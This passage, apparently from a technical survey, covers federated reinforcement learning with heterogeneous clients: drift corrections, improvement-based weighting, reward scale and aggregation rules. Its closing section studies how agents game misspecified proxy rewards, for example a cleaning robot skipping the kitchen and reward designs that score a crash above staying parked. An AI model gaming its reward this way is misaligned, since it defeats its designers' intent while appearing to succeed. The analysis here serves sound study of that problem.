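A client can also reduce drift by giving its own gradient less weight. With momentum, it follows

$$d_c=\beta\,g_c(\theta_c)+(1-\beta)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the average direction of all clients' steps in the previous round. Most of each step is then common to all clients. When the shared model stops moving, $u$ is zero and clients follow only $\beta g_c$, so the fixed point is the one that plain averaging would reach with a step size $\beta$ times as large. For the two quadratic clients, $\beta=0.1$ moves the fixed point from 0.604 to 0.778.

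FedSVRPG-M, from *Momentum for the Win* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), combines momentum with variance reduction. Each client uses its new trajectories to compute two gradients, one at its current policy and one at an earlier shared policy, and adjusts its update direction using the difference. Much of the sampling noise cancels because both gradients come from the same trajectories. The client has to reweight the trajectories for the second gradient, because the earlier policy would have produced them with different probabilities.

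FedSVRPG-M has no heterogeneity floor, however much the clients' environments differ, but it is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that its error bound falls as $(MHT)^{-2/3}$, faster than the $(MHT)^{-1/2}$ of their own method, Fast-FedPG. Reducing the bound tenfold takes about 32 times as much data with FedSVRPG-M and 100 times as much with Fast-FedPG. They also point out that Fast-FedPG gets a linear speedup and avoids the floor without momentum, so neither requires momentum.

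### Penalties on leaving the shared policy

FedKL, which Xie and Song proposed, keeps clients close to the shared policy by penalising changes in their action probabilities. In simplified form, each client maximises

$$J_c(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\Big],$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities. FedProx penalises the distance between the models' weights instead.

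The two penalties can weight the same changes very differently. Suppose a heating controller has one softmax parameter that sets the probability of heating. Raising it from 0 to 1 changes the probability from 50% to 73%, whereas raising it from 5 to 6 changes it only from 99.3% to 99.8%. FedProx applies the same penalty to both changes, but the divergence is about 50 times larger for the first. FedKL therefore restricts the changes that affect behaviour, at least in the states that clients visit.

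Neither penalty removes drift completely. In the quadratic example, adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-\bar\theta)^2$ to each client's loss and training to convergence in every round gives these results:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Fixed point | Rounds to close 99% of the gap to the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.759 | 23 |

The fixed point reaches 0.8 only as the penalty grows without limit, and by then the clients hardly move. Control variates can avoid this trade-off because they change the direction of a client's movement, not just its length.

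### Drift corrections on language models

The theoretical advantage of drift correction does not always appear in experiments. In *FGRPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four vision-language models with 3 to 11 billion parameters, using plain federated averaging, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and their own method. The models answered questions from the datasets Open-R1 (multi-step reasoning) and GEOQA (geometry), and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

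Chen and colleagues split the questions very unevenly among five clients, by difficulty for Open-R1 and by type of shape for GEOQA. A question is a starting state in reinforcement-learning terms, so the clients differed in their starting states but not in their dynamics or reward rule.

Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, SCAFFOLD was more accurate than plain averaging in four and less accurate in the other four, with a mean gain of 0.25 percentage points. FedProx was more accurate than plain averaging in five, with a mean gain of 0.46 points. Many of these differences are smaller than the reported standard deviations, which range from about 0.5 to 1.9 points, and the results table does not give the number of runs.

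One possible explanation is that drift was a small part of the problem. A language model that learns to answer hard questions does not necessarily get worse at easy ones, so the clients' optima may have been close together. Noise in the gradients may also have made the control variates inaccurate. The experiment does not measure drift directly, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

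### Weighting clients by their improvement

FGRPO changes the weights in the server's average. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model generates several answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for a critic, but it also discards information about how hard the question was. Chen and colleagues argue that the resulting updates are not comparable between clients.

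Each client therefore also reports its mean reward $\bar R_c$ from the end of local training. The server compares this with a moving average of the client's past rewards, $\varphi_c$, and divides by a measure $\sigma_c$ of how much the client's reward fluctuates. Ignoring a small constant that avoids division by zero, the weights are

$$h_c=\frac{\bar R_c-\varphi_c}{\sigma_c},\qquad w_c=\frac{\exp(h_c/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(h_j/\tau)}.$$

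The temperature $\tau$ falls from 2.5 to 1.5 during training, which makes the weights more selective. For example, suppose one of the five clients gains 5 percentage points over its past average, its $\sigma_c$ is at the minimum of 0.05, and the other four clients gain nothing. The improving client receives a weight of 27% early in training and 33% late, compared with 20% under equal weighting.

FGRPO had the highest total accuracy in all eight comparisons, ahead of the strongest baseline by 0.7 to 3.0 points. This consistency makes the results more convincing than those for SCAFFOLD. However, FGRPO also replaces the server's plain averaging step with an Adam-style optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The main comparison does not separate the effect of the weights from that of the optimiser.

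The accompanying theorem does not support the claim that the weights suppress the heterogeneity floor. In the theorem, the floor is proportional to $\exp(2h_{\max}/\tau_{\min})$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of $h_c$ and $\tau_{\min}$ is the lowest temperature. Equal weights would give a factor of 1, whereas $h_{\max}=3$ and $\tau_{\min}=1.5$ give a factor of about 55. The guarantee weakens as the weighting becomes more selective, so the evidence for FGRPO comes from its experiments.

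Tun and colleagues weight robots by improvement too, but measure it differently. They object to comparing a client with its own past, because different clients then have different baselines. In their method, FedDIA, each client instead measures the shared policy's return in its environment before local training and its own policy's return afterwards. The server rescales the improvements to lie between 0 and 1, with negative ones counted as zero, to get $I_c$. It also computes a difficulty score $D_c$, which is 1 where the shared policy earned least and 0 where it earned most. The client's score is

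$$I_c\,(1+\alpha D_c),$$

and a softmax turns the scores into weights. With $\alpha=1$, a client in the hardest environment scores twice as much as one in the easiest environment that improved equally. A client that did not improve scores zero, however hard its environment is.

The motivation for FedDIA is that clients in easy environments stop learning early. In a test with three seeds, a robot in an empty arena stopped improving after about 30 rounds of plain averaging, while a robot among dense obstacles was still improving at the end. Tun and colleagues then trained eight simulated robots that shared a reward but differed in the layout or density of obstacles, and so in dynamics. Across both the training environments and new ones, FedDIA had a mean success rate of 75.5%, compared with 68.7% for the best competing federated method. It also kept its advantage in simulated warehouse and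 living-space layouts without further training.

Weighting clients by their improvement makes sense when they are learning the same skill, such as avoiding obstacles, but it can be harmful when their objectives conflict. In the quadratic example, the common optimum is the shared model with the lowest mean loss. Ten local steps from there reduce client 1's loss by 0.28 and client 2's by 0.08, but neither improvement helps the federation. FedDIA would still give client 1 more weight, because its loss starts higher and falls more. This would move the server's model further from the optimum than equal weighting would.

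### Private parts of a shared network

If even the best common policy is inadequate, clients need policies that differ. Jin and colleagues describe each environment with a short vector, called an embedding, which the client learns and keeps private. The server averages the rest of the network as usual. In the heating example, the embedding might represent how quickly a house loses heat, and the shared layers would learn to use that information.

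In the waiting-state example, a network that receives a different embedding from each client can choose the right action for both and earn 90, while the best common policy without memory earns 81.8. The clients can still pool most of their experience because only the embedding differs.

The drawback is that no single policy is ready for a new client. Tun and colleagues note that a new environment may require adapting the private part further. Fitting a short vector should take much less data than training a whole network, but a new house would still need some experience before its controller worked well.

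### Averaging only with similar clients

*CAESAR* (Mak, Tan and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate Q-table for each client and averages it only with those of clients that seem to share its environment. In the paper's setting, the server does not know how many different environments there are or which client is in which, and environments may differ in dynamics and rewards.

The method relies on the fact that Q-tables for the same environment converge to the same optimum. For every pair of clients $i$ and $j$, the server keeps a probability $p_{ij}$ of including one in the other's average, and updates it as follows:

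1. After a period of local training, the server computes the mean absolute difference between the clients' Q-tables.
2. If the difference has fallen by more than a threshold since the last averaging, the server raises $p_{ij}$ by a fixed amount. Otherwise it lowers $p_{ij}$ by the same amount.
3. For client $i$, the server draws a set of candidates using these probabilities and keeps only those whose measured performance is better than client $i$'s.
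4. It combines the candidates' tables and moves client $i$'s table part of the way towards the result.

In CAESAR, the server stores the tables for the next comparison after averaging, because storing them before would let the averaging itself make two clients' tables look similar. With this timing, two clients from different environments tend to move apart again during local training, which lowers their probability of being averaged.

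The performance check prevents a good client from copying a worse one, but it is reliable only if the remaining candidates share an environment. If they do not, a client whose reward function gives larger rewards could pass the check without having a better policy. The published pseudocode also sums the selected tables without dividing by their number, so two identical tables would double the Q-values. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes averaging.

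Mak and colleagues tested CAESAR on a custom gridworld and on FrozenLake, a small grid with slippery ice and holes, and reported faster learning. Comparing Q-tables entry by entry is practical at this scale. For neural networks, the server would need a set of states on which to compare outputs, because two networks with different weights can produce the same Q-values.

### Sharing action probabilities

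Policy distillation trains one policy to match another's outputs, so the two need not have the same architecture. *FedHPD* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses distillation to share knowledge between clients without sharing parameters. Before training, the server generates a public set of states by running an agent in its own simulator. After every few rounds of local training, each client uploads its action probabilities in those states. The server averages the probabilities and sends the average back, and each client takes a gradient step to reduce the divergence between its own probabilities and the average.

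Sharing network outputs on public states avoids averaging networks whose weights represent the same policy in different ways. Communication also depends on the number of public states and actions instead of the size of the networks. With 1,000 states and four actions, each client would upload 4,000 numbers.

However, FedHPD does not resolve conflicts between environments. Jiang and colleagues study clients that have different networks and training settings but act in copies of the same environment. If two houses needed opposite actions in a public state, distillation would pull both controllers towards a random choice between those actions, much as averaging action probabilities does in PAvg. Local training could counteract this pull, but the shared information would not help.

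### Sharing behaviour models or critics

*FedGuide* (He and Joshi, 2026) keeps each client's whole policy local. It first trains a diffusion model on each client's existing data. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, in this case the actions that the client tends to take in a given state. The server groups similar models into a small number of experts, then sends each client a mixture weighted towards the experts most like its own model. Local training penalizes the client's policy for moving too far from this mixture.

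FedGuide was tested on simulated robots that differed in rewards and goals as well as dynamics, with eight clients on most tasks and ten on a set of manipulation tasks. Over five seeds, FedGuide and its variants generally earned higher mean returns than plain averaging, FedKL, FedSVRPG-M and the federated version of DDPG from Jin and colleagues. On a harder version of a robot-arm reaching task, plain averaging and FedKL fell to returns of about −1,000, federated DDPG stayed near −100, and FedGuide reached about 100. However, federated DDPG did best on the harder version of a hopping task.

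These comparisons partly measure the benefit of separate policies, because FedGuide trains one for each of the eight clients, while plain averaging trains a single policy for all of them. The main comparison does not include clients training alone, which would have been a useful baseline. The gains were modest on the manipulation tasks, where FedGuide's return rose from 767 to 939. He and Joshi attribute this to weak overlap between the clients' behaviour, since a robot learns little about grasping one object from pushing another.

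A FedGuide variant that also averages the clients' policies had returns that fluctuated more than standard FedGuide's in all nine environments over the last 20 rounds. On the ordinary reaching task, its fluctuation relative to the mean return was seven times that of standard FedGuide. These results are consistent with the idea that averaging repeatedly disrupts policies that have adapted to different environments, but they do not show that averaging always lowers the return.

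Clients can also keep their policies local but share the critic. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026) uses critics that predict the whole distribution of returns instead of the mean. Averaging can blur these distributions. Suppose client 1's return is −100 in the worst 10% of episodes and 10 otherwise, while client 2's is always 10. Averaging their predictions gives −45 for the worst 10%, which underestimates client 1's risk and predicts a risk that client 2 doesn't face.

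Each client keeps a buffer of its recent critics and builds a reference distribution from them, giving more weight to those that predict worse outcomes in the lower tail. After the server averages the critics, the client limits how far the new critic can be from this reference. This keeps some local information about rare accidents that averaging would otherwise remove.

Millard and colleagues tested this on a bandit problem (a task with no sequence of states), a gridworld and simulated highway driving. The bandit clients had different reward distributions, and the gridworld clients had different layouts and goals. The restricted critics blurred the distributions less and led to fewer catastrophes or accidents than baselines that used mean returns or trained without federation. The stability proof assumes a fixed policy, so it does not cover full training, in which the policy and critic change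 together.

### Optimising for the worst environment

FedRQ (Hwang and Hong, 2025, *Federated Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Environments*) keeps a single policy but replaces the average objective with the worst-case return over a set of environments. The set includes every client's environment and plausible variations of it. All the environments share a reward function and differ only in dynamics.

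Clients run Q-learning with an extra term that accounts for differences between these environments. For small problems, Hwang and Hong prove that the shared policy converges to the optimum of this worst-case objective. In continuous state spaces, a client cannot search every state for the lowest value, so it uses the expectile loss. This loss penalises errors in one direction more than the other, which can push an estimate towards the low end of the sampled values.

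The worst-case objective protects unusual clients, sometimes by greatly reducing the reward of the others. Suppose "switch" gives a reward of 1 per step to 99 clients and −0.01 to the last one, while "stay" gives everyone 0. The average objective favours switching, which earns a mean of about 0.99. The worst-case objective favours staying, which lowers the mean to 0 to spare one client a loss of 0.01 per step. For a heating controller this would usually be a bad trade, but it could be reasonable if the last client risked frozen pipes and the reward reflected the damage.

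### The rewards stay the same

None of these methods checks whether the rewards are right. Drift corrections bring the shared policy closer to the optimum for the rewards that clients train on, and personalisation does the same for each client separately. This is an improvement if those rewards match what the designer wants, but otherwise better optimisation can lower the true return.

For example, in both houses with the faulty motion sensor, turning the heating off overnight earns a higher proxy return than leaving it on, so control variates have no conflict to correct. Private embeddings would let each house reheat at a better time, but would not stop it from turning the heating off. Turning the heating off also scores higher on FedRQ's objective, because the worst proxy return across the two houses is −27.4 with the heating off and −32.0 with it on.

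Weighting clients by improvement could speed up the learning of a policy that raises the proxy return but lowers the true one. Suppose the shared controller keeps both houses at 20 °C, and each client learns during local training to turn the heating off. The proxy return rises by 4.6 points in the draughty house and by 0.3 in the sealed one. FedDIA would therefore give the draughty house more weight, and add a bonus because its initial return was lower. Under the true reward, however, the return falls by 18.5 points in the draughty house and by 5.9 in the sealed one, so the new policy does more harm to the client with the larger weight.

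## Averaging clients whose rewards differ

Clients can also have different rewards. Two families in identical flats may prefer different temperatures without either reward being wrong. The best common policy is much easier to find when only the rewards differ than when the environments do, but it depends on the units used for each client's reward.

### When rewards can be averaged

Suppose the clients share their transition probabilities, starting states and discount factor, and differ only in their rewards $r_c$. As mentioned earlier, the average objective is then that of one ordinary Markov decision process with the mean reward $\bar r=\frac1M\sum_c r_c$. Labbi and colleagues prove this in a few lines. If every client follows the same policy $\pi$, its states and actions have the same distribution in every client. One expectation therefore covers all of them, and the mean can move inside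 it:

$$\frac1M\sum_c J_c(\pi)=\frac1M\sum_c\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\bar r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is therefore optimal, and the hardness results for differing dynamics do not apply.

However, averaging rewards does not average the policies that clients prefer. Suppose the two flats lose heat as fast as the draughty house, so each extra degree uses 0.2 kWh an hour. One family is comfortable down to 18 °C and the other down to 21 °C. Both rewards deduct one point per kWh and 0.3 points per degree-hour below the family's limit. Alone, the second family would hold 21 °C, because each extra degree up to that limit gains 0.3 points an hour in comfort and loses 0.2 in energy. Under the mean reward, each degree between 18 °C and 21 °C gains only 0.15 points an hour and still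 loses 0.2, so the common policy holds 18 °C rather than a temperature in between.

Averaging the clients' optimal Q-values can also give a different policy from averaging their rewards. Suppose a robot can enter a room that gives every client a reward of 0.7, or a room with two doors, where one door gives a reward of 1 to client 1 only and the other gives 1 to client 2 only. Each client trained alone values the second room at 1 because it would pick the door that rewards it, so the averaged Q-values are higher for that room. A shared policy has to pick one door for both clients and earns a mean reward of 0.5 there. Averaging after every update avoids this mistake because each client then values the room using the shared Q-table.

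The proof fails at its first step when dynamics differ, because the same policy no longer produces the same states in every client. Suppose action A leads client 1 to state X and client 2 to state Y, while action B does the reverse. Client 1 receives a reward of 1 only in X, and client 2 receives a reward of 1 only in Y. Action A therefore gives each client a reward of 1, while action B gives each a reward of 0. But the mean reward is 0.5 in both states, so the two actions have equal value in the mean-reward problem.

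The result can also fail when clients start in different states. If clients with different rewards start in different rooms and later reach the same corridor, a policy that remembers the starting room can identify the client, but averaging the rewards discards that information.

### Clients with opposite rewards

Mak and colleagues give an extreme example of conflicting rewards, in which client 1 receives −1 for action 0 and +1 for action 1, and client 2 receives the opposite. The averaged Q-values are 0 for both actions, so neither client can use them to choose between the actions.

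The mean reward is zero everywhere, so every common policy has an average return of zero. Always taking action 1 gives client 1 its best result and client 2 its worst, while choosing the action by coin flip gives each client 0 on average. If the clients trained separately, each would get a return of 1. Drift correction cannot recover this loss, because no common policy has a higher average return.

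A common policy could do better if it observed its own rewards, which Labbi and colleagues' result does not allow for. Suppose the choice repeats forever with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that tries action 1 and switches if it loses a point earns a discounted total of 10 for client 1 and 8 for client 2. Such a policy needs the reward to be available after training, which might be true of a family's comfort complaints but usually isn't true of a score computed in a simulator.

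Mak and colleagues' gridworld has the same conflict. Agents start in the middle of a line of 11 positions. Half earn +1 at the right end and −1 at the left, and the other half have these rewards reversed. With 20 Q-learning agents and 30 random seeds, averaging all their Q-tables gave lower returns than averaging only those of agents with the same reward. In a version of CAESAR without its performance check, the server used only the Q-tables, not the rewards, and had almost stopped mixing the two groups by step 4,000 of 10,000.

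The server can detect a conflict between two clients but not its cause. Client 2's goal may be the opposite of client 1's, or a programmer may have entered a cost as a reward, and the numbers are identical in both cases. Separate policies solve the problem if the clients' goals differ. But if client 2's reward has the wrong sign, a separate policy makes client 2 better at doing the wrong thing, and someone needs to correct the reward.

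*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It treats differing rewards as preferences that a common policy should reconcile, and contrasts this with earlier work that treats them as noisy versions of one correct reward. Whether averaging reduces this noise depends on how the errors are distributed across clients.

### Scale acts as a voting weight

Multiplying a client's reward by ten multiplies the return of every policy by ten, so the client's best policy stays the same. But that client now counts ten times as much in the average objective. The table shows how many points an hour each of the two families gains by holding 21 °C instead of 18 °C.

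| Second family's reward | First family | Second family | Mean | Common policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.15 | 18 °C |
| Multiplied by 3.6 | −0.6 | +1.08 | +0.24 | 21 °C |
| Multiplied by 10 | −0.6 | +3.0 | +1.2 | 21 °C |

One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules. If the second family's manufacturer scored energy in megajoules instead of kilowatt-hours and adjusted the comfort weight to match, its rewards would be 3.6 times as large. Its controller would behave the same when trained alone, but the common policy would reverse.

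A client's behaviour does not reveal the right scale either. Alamdari and colleagues point out that rewards that differ only by a positive factor and an added constant lead to the same optimal policy.

The training algorithm can change these weights without anyone intending it. The Adam optimiser divides updates by the recent size of the gradient, so a client that uses it locally changes its parameters by about the same amount whatever the scale of its reward. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, has a similar effect. Plain gradient steps and averaged Q-values preserve the reward's scale. With an entropy bonus, the scale also affects a client's own best policy, because multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on that policy as dividing the temperature by ten.

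One remedy is to put all the rewards on a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues describe a normalisation that gives each client's worst policy a return of 0 and its best a return of 1. This removes differences in units, but it also removes real differences in how much is at stake, so a client that would lose a little comfort counts as much as one whose pipes would freeze.

Adding a policy that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose one family prefers 18 °C, two prefer 21 °C, and the controller can hold only those two temperatures. After normalisation, 21 °C wins by 2 points to 1. If the controller can also hold 8 °C, with 0 °C outside, all three families like that option least, so it scores zero and each family's scores for 18 °C and 21 °C move closer together. The totals become 2.54 for 18 °C and 2.40 for 21 °C, so 18 °C now wins.

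Normalisation is also hard to carry out in a federation. Each client would have to find its best and worst policies before training with the others, but it joined the federation to find the best one. The server never sees the rewards, so it cannot check whether a client has scaled its own honestly.

### Edits that leave the common policy unchanged

Adding the same constant to a client's reward at every step is harmless if episodes never end, since it adds the same amount to every policy's return. If a policy can end the episode early, the constant can change which policy has the highest return. For example, a robot that earns an extra point per step may avoid its goal because reaching it would end the episode.

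Designers more often add hints that make learning faster, such as a bonus for moving towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that such hints do not change the best policy if they have the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. This is called potential-based shaping. The agent receives a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and repays it when it leaves. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel:

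$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

If episodes end, the potential must be zero in the final state. The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so shaping shifts a client's return by the same constant under every policy. The average objective also shifts by a constant, so its best policy stays the same, even if every client has its own potential and dynamics.

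Averaging Q-values does not always preserve this guarantee. When the server averages after every update, the clients' hints together act like shaping with the mean potential $\bar\Phi$ in the averaged environment, plus an extra reward of

$$\frac{\gamma}{M}\sum_c\sum_{s'}\big(P_c(s'|s,a)-\bar P(s'|s,a)\big)\big(\Phi_c(s')-\bar\Phi(s')\big).$$

This extra reward is zero if the clients share either the potential or the dynamics. Otherwise it can differ between actions and change the learned policy.

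For example, suppose action A leads client 1 to state X and client 2 to state Y, and the episode then ends without any reward. Action B gives both clients a reward of 1 and ends the episode at once. Client 1's potential is 10 in X and client 2's is 10 in Y, all other potentials are zero, and the discount factor is 0.9. For A, each client receives a bonus of 9 and should then lose 10 when the episode ends. That loss is worth 9 after discounting, so the total is 0.

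However, client 2 has no potential in X, so the averaged table deducts only 5 there. The same happens in Y. The shared Q-value of A becomes $9-0.9\times5=4.5$, which is higher than B's value of 1, so the controller chooses A and earns nothing. Without shaping, the controller would have chosen B from the averaged table. Policy-gradient methods that use complete returns from each client avoid this error, because each client's bonus is deducted in full from its own return.

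### Natural policy gradient with private rewards

Yang, Cen and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence to the best common policy for clients that share dynamics but keep their rewards private. For a single agent, a natural policy gradient step multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{kQ(s,a)}$, where $k$ is the step size divided by $1-\gamma$. It then rescales the probabilities in each state to sum to 1.

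Unlike the ordinary softmax gradient, this step does not shrink in states the policy rarely visits. When clients share the same dynamics, the Q-function for their mean reward is the mean of their Q-functions for the same policy, so the federation needs only that mean to take the correct step.

FedNPG, their method, also works without a server, in a network where clients exchange information only with their neighbours. Each client keeps its own policy and an estimate of the mean Q-function, and repeats these steps:

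1. It takes a natural policy gradient step using its estimate, and averages the logarithms of the resulting action probabilities with its neighbours'.
2. It evaluates its new policy on its own reward.
3. It adds the change in its own Q-values to its estimate of the mean, then averages that estimate with its neighbours'.

The third step uses the group's objective to steer each client, which is similar in purpose to control variates. The exchanges preserve the overall mean, so the clients' estimates always average to the mean of their current Q-functions.

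With exact Q-values and a server that averages over all clients, the gap to the best common policy falls as $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. In a network that is not fully connected, it falls as $T^{-2/3}$, so reducing the gap tenfold takes about 32 times as many rounds rather than 10 times as many. With an entropy bonus, the gap to the best regularised policy shrinks by a constant factor each round. These rates hardly depend on the number of states and actions.

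Yang and colleagues' bounds have no heterogeneity floor, however much the rewards differ. This is partly because they measure the gap to the best common policy, while Labbi and colleagues measure it to the mean of the clients' own optima. Yang and colleagues' clients communicate after every policy update, so the result does not show that a client can take many local steps without drifting. Zhu and colleagues' Fast-FedPG allows local steps, but its fast rate also relies on shared dynamics.

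With a server, an error of $\delta$ in the Q-values can add as much as $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the bound. At a discount of 0.95, an error of 0.01 adds up to 8, when the largest possible return is 20. The analysis does not show a linear speedup. In a poorly connected network, Yang and colleagues' bound on the samples each client needs grows with the square root of the number of clients, though they describe the bound as loose.

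Shared dynamics may be unrealistic in one of the paper's examples, in which hospitals look for a common treatment policy but treatments work better for some populations than for others. If patients respond differently to the same treatment, the transition probabilities differ and the theorem does not apply. The paper's example of experts who rate a chatbot's answers in different fields fits better, since the experts can score the same answer differently. In both examples, the scale of the rewards still matters because, although the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a client that uses only the range from 0 to 0.1 has much less influence than one that uses all of it.

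### Ranking policies instead of adding rewards

Alamdari and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by using only the order in which each client ranks policies. They borrow from voting theory, where the Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. There are infinitely many stochastic policies, so instead of counting rivals, they score each policy by the share of all policies that a client ranks below it.

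To do this, they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a many-sided solid, and a client's return is a weighted sum of the frequencies. A policy's rank for a client is the fraction of the solid's volume where the client's return is lower than the policy's. Multiplying the client's reward by ten does not change this fraction.

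One can then choose a common policy that maximises either the sum of its ranks, as in the Borda count, or its lowest rank among the clients, which is the max-quantile rule. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy ranks above at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of all policies for every client, however many clients there are. This guarantee is modest, because the policy at the solid's centre of mass achieves it without using the clients' preferences. The max-quantile rule uses those preferences to look for a policy with a higher lowest rank.

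They also correctly claim that no higher guarantee is possible, but their example does not prove it. In the example, each client likes a different action. With three actions, the policy that chooses each a third of the time ranks above 56% of policies for every client, which exceeds the claimed limit of 44%. The limit is correct if each client instead dislikes a different action.

Another option is the proportional veto core, which lets any group with a given share of the clients block the same share of policies. Approval-based rules are harder to compute. Finding the policy that is optimal for the most clients is NP-hard, even approximately, although Alamdari and colleagues solve small cases with integer programming.

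The experiment tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one scenario, each of five clients had a reward that depended on a different warehouse, and the clients' penalties were scaled by random factors. The table shows results averaged over ten instances, with each client's return normalised to between 0 and 1. The Gini index measures inequality, and 0 means that all clients do equally well.

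| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total return | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Highest return for the worst-off client | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Maximising the total return almost ignored one client. Protecting the worst-off client did not solve the problem, because differences in scale also affect which client appears worst off. With ten clients who cared about overlapping sets of warehouses, the differences were smaller, and the geometric mean was 0.57 for maximising the total return and 0.65 for max-quantile.

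This experiment favours rules that ignore scale, since the scales were arbitrary and the measures use normalised returns. If some warehouses had stored explosives, larger penalties would have justified visiting them more often. The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, normalising the returns and adding them up. It therefore shows that raw totals can be unfair, but not that ranking by volume is better than normalisation.

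Ranking by volume also depends on how a designer lists the actions. Suppose a controller repeatedly chooses between "heat" and "off", and two clients want opposite actions. The max-quantile rule selects a policy that heats half the time. If the designer instead lists two compressor settings that are both too low to start the heat pump, "off" appears twice. The controller can still do the same things as before, but random policies heat less often, and the rule selects a policy that heats only 29% of the time.

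These methods are not federated either, because they need the transition probabilities and every client's reward in one place. Clients could perhaps estimate their own rankings by testing random policies locally and send only the ranks to the server. But Alamdari and colleagues used 500,000 random policies to estimate the rankings for a problem with 243 states, and a client could test that many in a simulator but not in a real house.

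## Misspecified rewards and how a single agent games them

Clients' rewards are usually proxies that an agent can game, but every rule for combining these rewards treats them as correct. Most of the evidence on how agents game rewards comes from agents that train alone.

### Two definitions of gaming

The claim that gaming lowers the true reward needs a baseline. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares every pair of policies. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order, whether or not training would produce either policy.

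*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines gaming relative to a single base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, which rules out functions that were never reasonable proxies. A policy optimised for the proxy games it if the policy earns less true reward than the base policy.

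Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The true reward is one point per clean room, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom, not the kitchen. If the robot has to choose a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable. To raise its proxy score, the robot must gain at least one point from the attic and bedroom, and neglecting the kitchen can remove only one point, so the true reward can't fall.

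Random policies change this. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 1. If it instead tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic or do nothing, its proxy score rises to 0.5 and its true score falls to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy can be hacked. The proof uses the fact that return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and stochastic policies can make that change. A proxy is therefore unhackable over all policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not prevent hacking.

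Nearly every hand-written reward is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, which they call arguably too strict, but training will not necessarily find the bad policies.

Under the other definition, whether the proxy is hackable depends on the base policy. If the base policy cleans each room independently with probability 0.5, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.82, and the base policy cleans 1.5 rooms on average. Any policy that maximises the proxy cleans at least two rooms, so the proxy is not hackable. If the base policy cleans each room with probability 0.9, the correlation is still 0.82, but the average rises to 2.7 rooms. One policy that maximises the proxy skips the kitchen and cleans only two rooms, so the proxy is hackable.

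Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more useful to a designer deciding whether to replace an existing controller. Skalse and colleagues' result explains why no simple check can guarantee that a proxy is safe to optimise.

### Three ways to write the wrong reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts misspecified rewards into three kinds. The traffic examples in the table come from that paper.

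| Kind | What is wrong | Traffic control | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right quantities have the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Too small a weight on discomfort |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the intended one | Mean speed instead of commuting time | Detected motion instead of people at home |
| Scope | The reward covers only part of the area or period that matters | Speed on highways but not on local streets | Temperature in the living room only |

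Published rewards for self-driving cars contain many specification errors. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely. Thirteen of the 19 rewarded, as well as good outcomes, habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Of the eight among these 13 that were examined closely, none separated the rewards for such habits from the rest of the reward or discussed whether they left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does.

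For nine of the ten papers, Knox and colleagues could compare the score of a trip in which the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway with the score of one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards score the crash higher.

They also calculated the share of trips, $p$, that must succeed for driving to score as well as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrival})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

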